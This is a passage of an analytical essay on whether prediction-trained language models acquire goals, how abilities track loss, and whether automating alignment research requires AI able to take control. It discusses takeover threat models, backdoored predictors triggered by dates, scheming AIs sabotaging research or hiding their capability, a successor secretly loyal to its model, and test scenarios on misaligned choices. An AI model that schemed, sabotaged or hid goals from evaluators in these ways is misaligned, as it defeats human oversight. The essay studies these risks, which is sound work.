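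Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. This is the most direct method proposed for working out the order, but it requires knowing in advance what the separate skills are. In real language models, the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes rather than at one. Under the theory, this means that several skills contribute to each of these tokens. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might explain it more simply, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They also treat skills as independent, although some surely build on others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training.

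How hard a skill is to learn matters too, not just its frequency. In the artificial task, there are 161,700 ways to choose three digits out of 100. If a subtask depended on six digits, there would be about 1.2 billion. Learning either version would save exactly 1 bit per use, so training would reward them equally, but a network would probably take far longer to find the six digits. The maze model that never learned to search had a similar problem, since every training route rewarded choosing the right corridor.

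A difficult skill may also appear with little warning. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually build the internal features a task requires while still performing poorly, and then suddenly master the whole task.

### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Researchers can measure which abilities models have at each level of loss, instead of predicting each skill from its frequency. Earlier work mostly compared models by size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and concluded that one couldn't predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models.

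Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argued that loss predicts a model's abilities better than size does. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tests, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on.

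On eight of the tests, which covered trivia, reading and common sense, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, two with questions from school and professional exams and two with mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 (about 3.2 bits per token, since developers usually compute loss with natural logarithms). Some critics had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, so Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models assigned to the right answers in the exams, and found the same threshold.

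This is good evidence that loss and ability go together under fixed conditions. But someone who had seen only models with losses above 2.3 could not have known that examination scores would start to rise at 2.2. Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models past it, and they warn that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales. They also note that loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so the 2.2 threshold doesn't carry over to other developers' models.

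Later work found the relationship less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse as loss improved, or showed no clear trend. The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On a test of questions about a conversation, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than those trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

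Two other papers support a narrower claim about models trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the training data determines how loss on one body of text relates to loss on another, whereas model size, training settings and even large differences in design have little effect. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work and assumes that models with the same training data and equal loss have equal abilities. Developers can use this assumption to choose between designs by comparing the loss of small models, but they can't use it to predict which abilities will appear at a loss that no model has reached. The paper is therefore compatible with the sceptical one, which Lourie also led, because models with the same loss could share abilities that nobody predicted.

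### Equal loss with different abilities

Even when models are trained on the same data, equal loss doesn't always mean equal ability, and many of the exceptions involve reasoning. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 3 billion parameters on the same data, one with a standard method and the other with a method called Nexus, which favours changes to the network that improve its predictions on several kinds of text at once. The models' losses were almost identical, but the Nexus model did much better at school mathematics problems.

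Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, changed the network's design instead. A language model passes each token through a series of layers that each do a fixed amount of computation. The researchers compared an ordinary 24-layer model with a "looped" model that ran through the same 12 layers twice. They also trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that made successive blocks of layers resemble each other.

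The table gives mathematics scores for the changed models and the ordinary models they were compared with. The Nexus models' scores come from a different test than the others, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Change | Loss or perplexity, ordinary → changed | Mathematics score, ordinary → changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nexus training method | Loss 1.606 → 1.602 | 44% → 59% |
| 12 layers run twice | Perplexity 7.40 → 7.90 | 29.3% → 34.3% |
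| 24 layers with similar blocks | Perplexity 7.40 → 7.38 | 29.3% → 36.4% |

The looped model was better at mathematics than the ordinary model, even though its loss was about 0.09 bits per token higher, 90 times the gap in the example of the commas and the calculation. It was worse at recalling facts, with 9.3% right against 11.2%. Saunshi and colleagues explain that recall depends on how many parameters a model has, whereas many reasoning problems depend more on how many steps it can carry out one after another. When they trained small networks to add 32 three-digit numbers, a single layer run once got none of the sums right, but a single layer run twelve times got 99.6% right. *LoopFormer* (2026) also reports that extra loops improve reasoning in models with the same number of parameters.

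Lower loss can come with worse reasoning. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied models that contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Adding sub-networks steadily lowered the loss and improved answers to trivia questions, but beyond a certain point it made the models worse at mathematics. Among models with the same training loss, those that did more computation per token reasoned better.

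Most of these models are small, and some of the differences may not persist in larger ones. The Nexus model also did slightly worse than the comparison model on a test of graduate-level science questions. Measuring loss on better-chosen text would have revealed some of its advantage, because its loss on a separate collection was 0.012 lower. But the experiments are consistent with the loss calculation, which shows that one skill can change a lot while the average loss barely changes.

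Developers can change the order again after pretraining. If a calculation helps with one token in 10,000, pretraining rewards it only weakly. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers, the same calculation might determine whether the model earns any reward. This may partly explain why models have advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check much of the work. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift performance substantially even when the computation spent on pretraining stays the same.

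But the effects of pretraining can persist. Nakamura and colleagues found that neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at answering time removed the disadvantage of the models with too many sub-networks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in how strongly training kept their weights small. The version with the lowest loss, 2.609, did worse after further training on reasoning than versions that had started at 2.621 and 2.706, so choosing the model with the lowest loss would not have given the best reasoning results.

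### When a reduction limits the delay

An actual reduction is much better evidence about timing. If B reduces to A, and a machine does A well enough for the reduction, then anyone who has the machine can do B by running the reduction. For example, spoken questions can be answered by using one program to transcribe the question, another to answer it in writing, and a third to read the answer aloud. Once machines could transcribe speech and answer written questions, they were bound to answer spoken ones soon after.

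How far B lags behind A depends partly on reliability. If B takes 100 calls to A, all of which must be right, a machine with an error rate of 1 in 100 must reduce it to about 1 in 2,000 to complete B 95% of the time. That takes a little over four halvings, so if the error rate halves every year, B arrives about four years after A. Checking answers and retrying could shorten the delay, while errors that persist in every version could make it much longer.

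The reduction must also be affordable. If 100 calls to A cost ten times what people will pay for B, and prices halve every year, B won't be worth doing for over three years. Prices can fall while reliability improves, so in this example the longer wait for reliability would still determine when B becomes practical.

The machine that does A must also accept the instances that the reduction produces and give usable answers. The trick of hiding a legal question in a French pronoun fails here because a translator can avoid the pronoun. A machine may also handle ordinary requests well but do badly on the long, peculiar ones that a reduction generates. Finally, somebody has to know the reduction, because a proof that one exists wouldn't help a company that can't write it down.

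If task B reduces to task A, machines can't master B much later than A. The reduction doesn't tell us when they will master A, and they may master B much earlier by another route, as they did with champion-level chess. Every other task people can do reduces to a truly AI-complete task, so an AI-complete task must be among the last that machines master. This supports the old expectation that such tasks would come late, but only at the standard for which the reductions work. When a machine meets a lower standard, such as an average professional's in translation, we can't infer that machines will soon master every other task.

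### Does automating alignment research require a dangerous AI?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. Many researchers hope AI will do much of this work, because people may work too slowly to finish it before AI becomes far more capable. Pessimists answer that AI can't contribute much to alignment until it is competent enough to cause a catastrophe, so its help would come too late to be safe.

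The pessimists' claim resembles a completeness argument. Good alignment research seems to require planning, original ideas and an understanding of how a deceptive system might behave, and an AI could use the same abilities to take control from people. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* makes the related claim that the whole alignment problem "has to be solved at a minimum strength and difficulty level". Yudkowsky thinks people can't work only on weak, safe systems, and that a failure on the first really dangerous attempt would be fatal.

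The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that safely does every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence directly. Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to take control could do alignment research at this level, partly because an AI that had taken control would eventually need to align its own successors.

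The pessimists claim that an AI able to do the research could take control, so the ability to take control would arrive no later than the ability to do the research. Carlsmith makes the converse claim, that an AI able to take control could do the research, which would reverse the order. If both are right, the two abilities arrive together. So Carlsmith's claim, even if true, doesn't guarantee a period in which AI can do the research but can't take control.

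In the LessWrong discussion of *can we safely automate alignment research*, a commenter objected to Carlsmith's claim, suggesting that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would be more likely to succeed at taking control than at doing alignment research. Carlsmith granted that, at some levels of ability, an AI might be able to take over but not do top-level research, provided that its plan didn't require building more capable AIs. The commenter also pointed out that people will restrict the AIs they use for research, whereas an escaped AI would be free of those restrictions.

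The pessimists' claim would be much stronger if taking control reduced to alignment research, but nobody has described such a reduction, and the conditions on interface and reliability both give reason to doubt that one exists. A system that only proposes experiments and reads the results can't carry out a takeover unless someone gives it the means to act. Research also tolerates failure, since a laboratory can discard nine bad ideas and keep the tenth, while a takeover might need a long series of actions to succeed without anyone noticing. However, restrictions and human checking can fail, and a system that does research without supervision needs wide access to computers. Yudkowsky's point about the first dangerous attempt also applies, because the last step of alignment research may have to work without a trial run.

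Even if the two abilities arrive together, the AI wouldn't necessarily try to take control. Carlsmith takes this danger very seriously, but thinks developers might avoid producing AIs that scheme against them, or detect and correct the ones that do. Being able to do the research is not enough to make an AI useful, because an AI that schemed could sabotage its research or hide how good it was.

Alignment research also consists of many tasks, and AI needn't become capable of them all at once. Carlsmith distinguishes work that people can check by experiment or proof from conceptual work, which they mostly have to check by thinking about whether an argument is right. If training on checkable tasks changes the order in which abilities appear, the experimental work should come first, and Carlsmith hopes to use it to improve the methods for checking the rest. One commenter doubted that this would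 be enough, because a person can usually confirm a gap that an AI finds in a paper but has no easy way to confirm its report that nothing is missing.

By 2026 AI was doing a good deal of research, such as writing most of Anthropic's code under engineers' direction and solving open problems in mathematics. The models that do this work have not taken control from people. Unless they were able to take control but didn't try, substantial research doesn't require that ability. This is evidence against the broadest version of the pessimists' claim, but not against the version about top-level alignment research, because code and proofs are unusually easy to check.

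Both sides have reason to worry because progress in AI capabilities is easier to check than progress in alignment. Developers can measure capabilities by test scores or revenue, while alignment researchers often depend on human judgement, which can be wrong. Carlsmith agrees that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, and therefore supports limits on how fast companies advance capabilities.

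## Does a system trained to predict want to predict?

Training a model to predict text gives little reason to expect that it will want to predict, although it can still write the words of characters who want things, and later training can add goals. Whether an AI that could take control from people would try to do so depends on its goals. Some people infer such goals from the completeness argument for prediction, but their inference skips several steps. They reason that perfect text prediction would take great intelligence, so a model that comes close must be very intelligent, and anything that intelligent must be pursuing something, perhaps accurate prediction or some aim that no person shares.

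### The missing premises

Inferring that a system wants to predict because it was trained to predict requires three premises that no AI-completeness argument supplies. The first is that the model's own computation comes to aim at the training objective. The second is that this computation selects actions to bring about an outcome, rather than only assigning probabilities. The third is that what is true of an ideal predictor is also true of a real one.

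Training a system to predict may not produce one that aims at low loss, because many different computations predict well. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, list several things a very capable language model might be internally, including a loose collection of heuristics, a program that picks a human to simulate, an agent that minimises its own loss, a deceptive agent that seeks power, and a predictive model of the world. Any of these could do well on the training text, so we can't tell from a low loss which one we have.

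Predicting something doesn't require trying to bring it about. A program can accurately predict tides years ahead without affecting the sea. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares says that an AI has wants "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps reorienting towards some target whatever obstacles it meets. A blender that blends apples doesn't meet this test, but it would if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. When a text becomes hard to predict, a good base model spreads its probabilities more widely, and it has no reason to steer the text back to something easy. But if the text is a story about a determined burglar who finds the door locked, the model may well have the burglar try the window. The burglar wants to get in by Soares's test, but it's much less clear that the model wants anything.

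An ideal predictor can't use its output to serve a goal of its own, because any departure from the true probabilities would raise its loss, and it would no longer be ideal. A predictor can do this only if it is imperfect, or if its input is so unlike the training text that there are no true probabilities to match.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Suppose a model trains on letters from a bank's advisers. Each letter describes a customer and two products, then recommends one. In every letter, the product that suits the customer better also pays the adviser more commission, and the advisers recommend it 90% of the time. The model could learn either that advisers recommend what suits the customer or that they recommend what pays them more. Either way, it would give the same probabilities on every training letter, with an average loss of 0.47 bits per recommendation.

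Then somebody asks about a case in which the suitable product pays a lower commission. The predictor that learned the commission rule gives that product a probability of 10%, while the other predictor gives it 90%. If the advisers are honest, the first predictor will lose about 3 bits on each such case, but no number of letters like the old ones would have revealed the difference between the two.

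Neither predictor needs a goal of its own. They differ in how they model advisers' aims, and a wrong model could still harm a customer who follows the advice. Another predictor could behave like the honest one except when a letter is dated after the end of training, when it would recommend sending the money to a particular account. Its training loss would also be the same. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that if we know only that a model was trained on prediction, it could do anything on unfamiliar inputs, so we can't safely use it.

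These possibilities aren't equally likely, though. The commission rule is about as simple as the honest one, so training could easily produce it by accident. The predictor that watches for dates needs extra machinery that never reduced the loss on any letter, so anyone who fears it needs to explain how training would produce that machinery.

### An actress or the laws of physics?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky uses the example of an actress to explain how a mind could produce your exact words without being like you. An actress who has studied you closely enough to guess which mistakes you'll make can make them on stage without being prone to them herself. Similarly, predicting how to chip a flint handaxe doesn't mainly involve behaving like a handaxe. Yudkowsky adds that working out exactly who is talking is harder mental work than saying that person's next word.

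Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same idea to friendliness in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that "a predictor of birds does not become a bird", so a model that has learned to produce friendly text needn't be friendly. They expect that once it becomes much more intelligent, it will pursue something very different from any human goal.

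This is a good reason not to infer a model's character from its text, but a much weaker reason to think that the model has some other character. An actress has needs and opinions of her own because she had a life before she took the part. A base model has had only its training in prediction, and it is disputed whether that produces anything comparable.

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed a different view, simulator theory, in which there is no agent behind the characters a model writes. In this view, the model is like the laws of physics, and the characters are like things that happen under those laws. The laws of physics govern every movement of a student's pen, but if the student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student. Similarly, a model can write a scene with a burglar and a guard, give each of them aims and plans, and let either one win. Hubinger and colleagues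 think Janus was basically right that people can steer a predictor towards simulating agents with very different goals. But they doubt that a capable model could simulate just one author at a time, since what people write depends on what is going on around them.

Janus argued that a system that wanted to predict well would produce text that is easy to continue, look for ways to become a better predictor, and resist attempts to switch it off. Training a system to predict doesn't reward any of these behaviors.

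A model described as a simulator can still do harm, because if software carries out the commands a character writes, the character's aims have effects outside the story. Under both the actress view and the simulator view, the model says what the character would say in nearly all ordinary text. The views differ about what happens when the character's aims conflict with any aims attributed to the model itself.

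### The comparison with evolution

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that people who call a model "just" a next-token predictor are confusing what shaped a mind with what it thinks about. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, but a person doing arithmetic is thinking about carrying the one, and a monk can choose lifelong celibacy. Similarly, a model trained on prediction needn't think about prediction. Alexander's example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, a process that looks nothing like consulting a list of which tokens tend to follow which. The researchers found that the model represents quantities such as the running character count as positions on curves in six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the curves.

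The comparison with evolution is evidence against the idea that a model trained to predict wants to predict, but it also supports a pessimistic argument. Evolution made animals that want food and sex, not as many descendants as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares note that our ancestors' tastes led them to healthy meals on the savannah, while much the same tastes now lead people to Oreos. By analogy, whatever makes a model act friendly today may make it act differently once it can invent new options for itself.

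Evolution favours wants that lead to useful actions, because genes spread according to the effects of an animal's actions over its lifetime. Pretraining, by contrast, scores a model's probabilities against existing text, which the model's predictions can't change.

### How short-sighted is prediction training?

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes several senses of "myopic", or short-sighted, a word people often apply to next-token prediction. Prediction training is myopic in only one of those senses.

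Training a system on prediction rewards thinking ahead. For example, working out how the opponent would reply to a move can help the system predict whether a strong chess player will make it.

Training also rewards computation that only helps predict later tokens. In a transformer, the computation at each token can use results from earlier tokens, and training adjusts the earlier computations to make those results useful. After "The Eiffel Tower", the next word is easy to guess, but models already start retrieving facts, such as the tower's location, that might only be useful in a later sentence. In informal experiments at Conjecture, an AI company, researchers trained models without this adjustment. Removing it did little harm to models with 117 million parameters and more harm as the models grew to 1.5 billion. The researchers published no figures and warn against treating this as strong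 evidence. A model with limited capacity may therefore predict the current token slightly worse in order to predict later ones better.

Prediction training doesn't reward a model for changing the text to make it easier to predict. Suppose that after a certain phrase, half of all texts continue with "yes" and half with "no". The text after "yes" is completely predictable, while the text after "no" adds 6 bits of loss. A model that gives each word its true probability has a loss of 1 bit on the word and an average of 3 bits on the text after it, 4 in total. If the model instead gives "yes" a probability of 90% because the text after it is easier to predict, its average loss on the word rises to 1.74 bits. Its average loss on the later text is still 3 bits, because half of the texts continue with "no" whatever the model predicts, so the bias raises the total loss by 0.74 bits.

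In ordinary pretraining, the model is given the real text up to each point, regardless of what it predicted earlier, so it can't lower its loss by making the text easier to predict. If the model instead wrote the text itself, and training penalized it for giving the whole text a low probability, always writing "yes" would cut the loss from 4 bits to zero.

A commenter on the same post gives an example with Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A model that has to give the tenth and then the eleventh could write the tenth as 55.0000000000034. It could then read the ninth number, 34, from the final digits and add it to 55 to get 89. But training would remove this trick, because the extra digits make the prediction of "55" worse, and at the next step the model reads the true "55" instead of its own version. The model can still keep the 34 in its internal activations,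 and training does reward that kind of preparation.

The training objective ignores the consequences of predictions only if the text is independent of the model. That independence weakens when developers train models on text that AI systems have written or influenced, because a model may then be predicting text that depends on its own behaviour. Nobody is sure how this affects the model. Even an objective that ignores consequences doesn't guarantee a model that ignores them, though it removes one reason to expect the model to care. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to predict better, but they make an exception for a model that is predicting an agent who would do so.

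### A planner inside the predictor

Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 how a predictor might get goals. Cohen and Hutter (2025) reconstruct his argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where it is one of six they try to refute. In their reconstruction, predicting people very well sometimes requires deciding what to think about. For example, a predictor guessing how a detective novel ends has to choose which clues to pursue. Something inside the predictor must make these choices, and it makes them for the sake of an accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources, so this inner planner will try to gain that control.

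Cohen and Hutter reply that an accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, whereas seizing control makes most sense for long-term ones. Their main reply is that the planner would have no reason to look for ways to influence the outside world. It has only seen its choices affect the computation it is part of, which ends once the prediction comes out. It could believe that its choices affect only this computation, or that they also affect a computer on Earth and, through it, the world. Both theories fit everything it has seen, but the planner would favor the first because it is much simpler.

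Cohen and Hutter argue that the wider theory adds complexity even if a predictor of human behaviour must already know a lot about the Earth, including its computers. To choose between actions, a planner must know what would happen if it did something else. A model of the Earth describes only what the computer actually does, so the theory needs additional rules to connect that model to everything the planner might have done.

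The reply is persuasive for pretraining, but it assumes that the planner's choices have never had observable effects outside the model. Once developers give a model a web browser and train it on the results, its choices do have such effects, and the narrower theory no longer fits. Yudkowsky's argument also makes an assumption, that a single planner reasons about its goal in general terms. An imperfect predictor might instead direct its attention with thousands of separate habits, none of which represents a goal.

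Cohen and Hutter also argue, more simply, that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. This offers limited reassurance, because no human has ever had the opportunity either. The training text contains no example of what a person would do with such power, so imitating that text well doesn't settle what the imitator would do with it.

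### The malign prior

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that even an ideal form of prediction could go wrong because of goals inside the hypotheses it considers. Some of the short programs that Solomonoff induction favours describe whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. As Cohen and Hutter restate the argument, it then goes like this:

1. The beings work out that a predictor in some other universe might be simulating theirs as a possible explanation of its data.
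2. They pick an important and exploitable world at random, and broadcast the observations that a predictor there would be trying to explain.
3. If they happen to pick our world, the program that describes their universe predicts our data correctly and gains weight.
4. At a critical moment they broadcast a deliberate mistake, chosen to make the predictor's users do something that serves the beings' interests.

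Solomonoff's guarantee about total loss doesn't rule this out. Suppose the beings' program and an honest program each have half the weight. When the beings make their mistake, the true continuation still gets a probability of about one half, so the mistake adds only 1 bit to the predictor's total loss. The beings' program then loses nearly all its weight, but that one mistake may have been enough to achieve their aim.

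The dispute is about how much weight the beings would have. A complete explanation of our data has to specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe the data comes from. Suppose specifying the location takes 500 bits. Christiano thought this left room for a shorter explanation. If beings broadcast only from important places, and there are 2³⁰⁰ of those, specifying the right one takes 300 bits.

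Cohen and Hutter object that a program could save the same 200 bits by choosing directly from the important places, without describing any beings. This works only if a short program can define "important and exploitable" without including someone who cares about the answer. Cohen and Hutter think it can. They also find the beings' scheme far-fetched, since it would take a lot of resources and the beings could never check whether it had worked. They add that if the beings were the simpler explanation, we should believe that something like Descartes's demon is feeding us our own experiences. Christiano claims only that the argument may be correct for the advanced AI that people end up building.

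Little of this applies to imperfect predictors. A language model does a limited amount of computation per token, so it can't simulate a universe until a civilisation evolves in it. Training makes many small changes to one network in whatever direction lowers the loss, rather than comparing all programs by length. A more ordinary worry might still apply, that some part of a network predicts well throughout training and then misbehaves at a particular moment. This is the same problem as the bank predictor that checks for dates. An argument for it would have to be based on how networks learn, since Solomonoff's weights have no bearing on it.

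### Predicting text by other AIs

Hubinger and colleagues describe a danger that doesn't require the predictor to have goals. They think of a language model as predicting what a camera would show, where the "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. The model treats a prompt as words the camera has shown and infers what sort of world would produce them. Someone could use such a model to do research by prompting it with the start of a project and having it predict the results a year later.

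The model may infer something the user didn't intend. Given text saying that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, it might infer that he went home to family. If it has also learned that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might instead infer that he left because of an earthquake.

For text from the future, the model may infer that the author is an AI. Suppose it expects AIs to write 10% of the papers in some future collection. It also expects half of the AIs' papers to be brilliant, compared with 1% of people's. If the user asks for a brilliant paper, the probability that the model will imitate an AI author is

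0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%.

If some of the AIs that write text are malign, an accurate predictor will sometimes write what a malign AI would write, such as a research plan with a hidden flaw. Asking for better work increases this risk, because better work is more likely to have an AI author.

This worry applies much more directly to imperfect predictors than the malign prior does. Hubinger and colleagues point out that you shouldn't trust a person who is doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence, even though the person isn't superintelligent. The same goes for a human-level model. A weak model's imitation would be less dangerous but also less useful. AI authors are also no longer only a future possibility, since AI now writes most of the code at a company like Anthropic.

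Despite all this, Hubinger and colleagues are fairly hopeful about predictors. They think it is easier to get a model to adopt prediction than any other objective they know of, because prediction is so simple. They would then use careful prompts and further training to make the model predict people rather than malign AIs.

### Goals from later training

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects superintelligent AI to be ruthless, meaning willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its ends. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) attributes this to the pursuit of outcomes rather than to prediction. An AI that can found companies or invent new sciences must have some way of finding actions that work, and Byrnes thinks only two are feasible in practice. The AI may want certain outcomes and search for actions that lead to them, which is what reinforcement learning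 tends to produce. Or it may predict what a skilled person would do and then do it, which Byrnes called "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He doesn't expect an AI that works by imitation to be ruthless by default, because most of the people it imitates aren't.

Byrnes thinks imitation can't lead to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position went from the Stone Age to modern science without anyone giving them training text. For the models to do the same, Byrnes argues, something would have to select new ideas by whether they work, and this selection would gradually replace the influence of human writing. A commenter objected that people did all this without being ruthless, so a good enough imitation of people should be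 able to do the same. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying mathematics, but not the process that turns one into the other.

Models solved open problems later in 2026, which shows that they can go beyond what people had written, at least in mathematics. But developers also use reinforcement learning on mathematics, so this doesn't settle how far imitation alone could go.

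Prediction is only one possible source of goals for the AI agents people now use. Seth Herd lists several others in *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents* (2025), including fine-tuning, conclusions an agent reaches while reasoning in writing, and new beliefs that change what an old goal means. For example, an agent that cares about persons might come to believe that self-aware AI agents are persons. Herd also thinks that models mostly predict by simulating, including simulating the goals and values in human writing. Those goals could conflict with the ones from later training.

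In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen rejects the view that language models are just simulators and that small amounts of fine-tuning won't move them far from that. Gillen once taught this view in a public presentation, and some researchers hoped that a predictor would remain safe after a little fine-tuning. Gillen now attributes the mistake partly to trying too hard to learn from whichever technology was doing best at the time.

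During reinforcement learning, developers commonly penalise a model for departing from the base model's probabilities, to keep it close to its predictive base. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this protection can fail. The way the penalty is calculated suggests why. If the base model gives an action a probability of *p*, an agent that always takes the action incurs a penalty proportional to log₂(1/*p*). In a situation unlike any in its training text, a careful predictor can't be sure what a person would do, so it might give some harmful action a probability of 1 in 1,000. The penalty for taking that action every time is only about 10 bits, and an agent that expects a large enough reward will accept it.

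## What has been measured about the goals of models trained by prediction?

Experiments suggest that prediction training gives a model many characters and expectations about how they behave, and that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it expects its grader to reward. None of these experiments tested whether a base model steers text towards whatever is easy to predict, so they neither confirm nor refute the idea that a predictor has prediction as its goal. Most of them also used models that are no longer pure predictors, because developers post-train the models people use. Observing such a model can't show which stage of training caused its behaviour, so the most informative experiments change one stage and leave the others alone.

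### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the model already represented words that rhyme with "grab it" before it began the second line, which it then wrote to lead to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in the activations, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". As with the edited Othello boards, this shows that the model was using the information it represented.

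*What's the plan?* (2026) used simpler methods on many models. The researchers could change which rhyme a model reached, or which answer it gave to a question, by editing its activations. The paper also cites older evidence of planning. When people bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes an argument for that answer, so it must have considered the answer before writing the argument.

Prediction training would reward this kind of planning, because the words in the middle of a line depend on the word at the end. A model that represents likely rhymes in advance can better predict middle words such as "hunger" and "starving". The result supports the view that prediction training isn't short-sighted in every sense. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so the experiment can't show that prediction training alone produced the planning.

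A planned rhyme is somewhat like a goal, since the model found another way to rhyme when the researchers blocked the first. But the target comes from the poem and disappears when the poem ends. Rhyming would not help a model predict an unrhymed poem. A goal in the full sense would have to guide the model's actions across varied circumstances, and these experiments give no evidence that rhyming does.

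### Changing what the training text says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of pretraining in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI. One model had ordinary web text, and another had web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, such as news articles and stories, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

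The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. The invented documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles, but not those in the 1,503 based on textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

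| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because they raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the others. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% may partly reflect models with no consistent preference.

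Some of the effect survived post-training. After identical fine-tuning, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. But the model trained with bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. After post-training, adding good examples only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with misaligned action rates of 15.2% and 13.2%.

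These results fit simulator theory, in which a model plays characters the way its training text leads it to expect them to behave. We can't tell from the results whether the model has aims of its own. The questions measure what the model predicts an AI assistant would do, and Yudkowsky's actress would also play the part differently after reading a different script. The models were also too weak to carry out any of the plans they chose. The researchers trained each model only once and didn't use reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily.

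### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend this idea to AI assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, talking to an AI assistant is roughly like talking to a character in a story that the model is writing. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gives the example of Claude once promising to bring Anthropic's staff their snacks itself, dressed in a blazer and tie. It seems unlikely that anyone would train a model to say this, but a human character might say it.

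*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a more systematic test. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional situations in which an AI could pursue its assigned goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competitor's research. The model chose the unethical action more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude. The researchers think that post-training had improved the Claude character, and that under other names the model fell back on the expectations about AIs it had learned in pretraining.

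The effect of the name is good evidence that behaviour depends on which character the model is writing, but weaker evidence that the model has no agency apart from its characters. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model might have sources of agency outside the Assistant. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, even after training on documents about Claude's character. They interpret this as a sign that the model hasn't fully taken on the persona, but the two questions may just lead the model to write different characters.

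### Narrow training with broad effects

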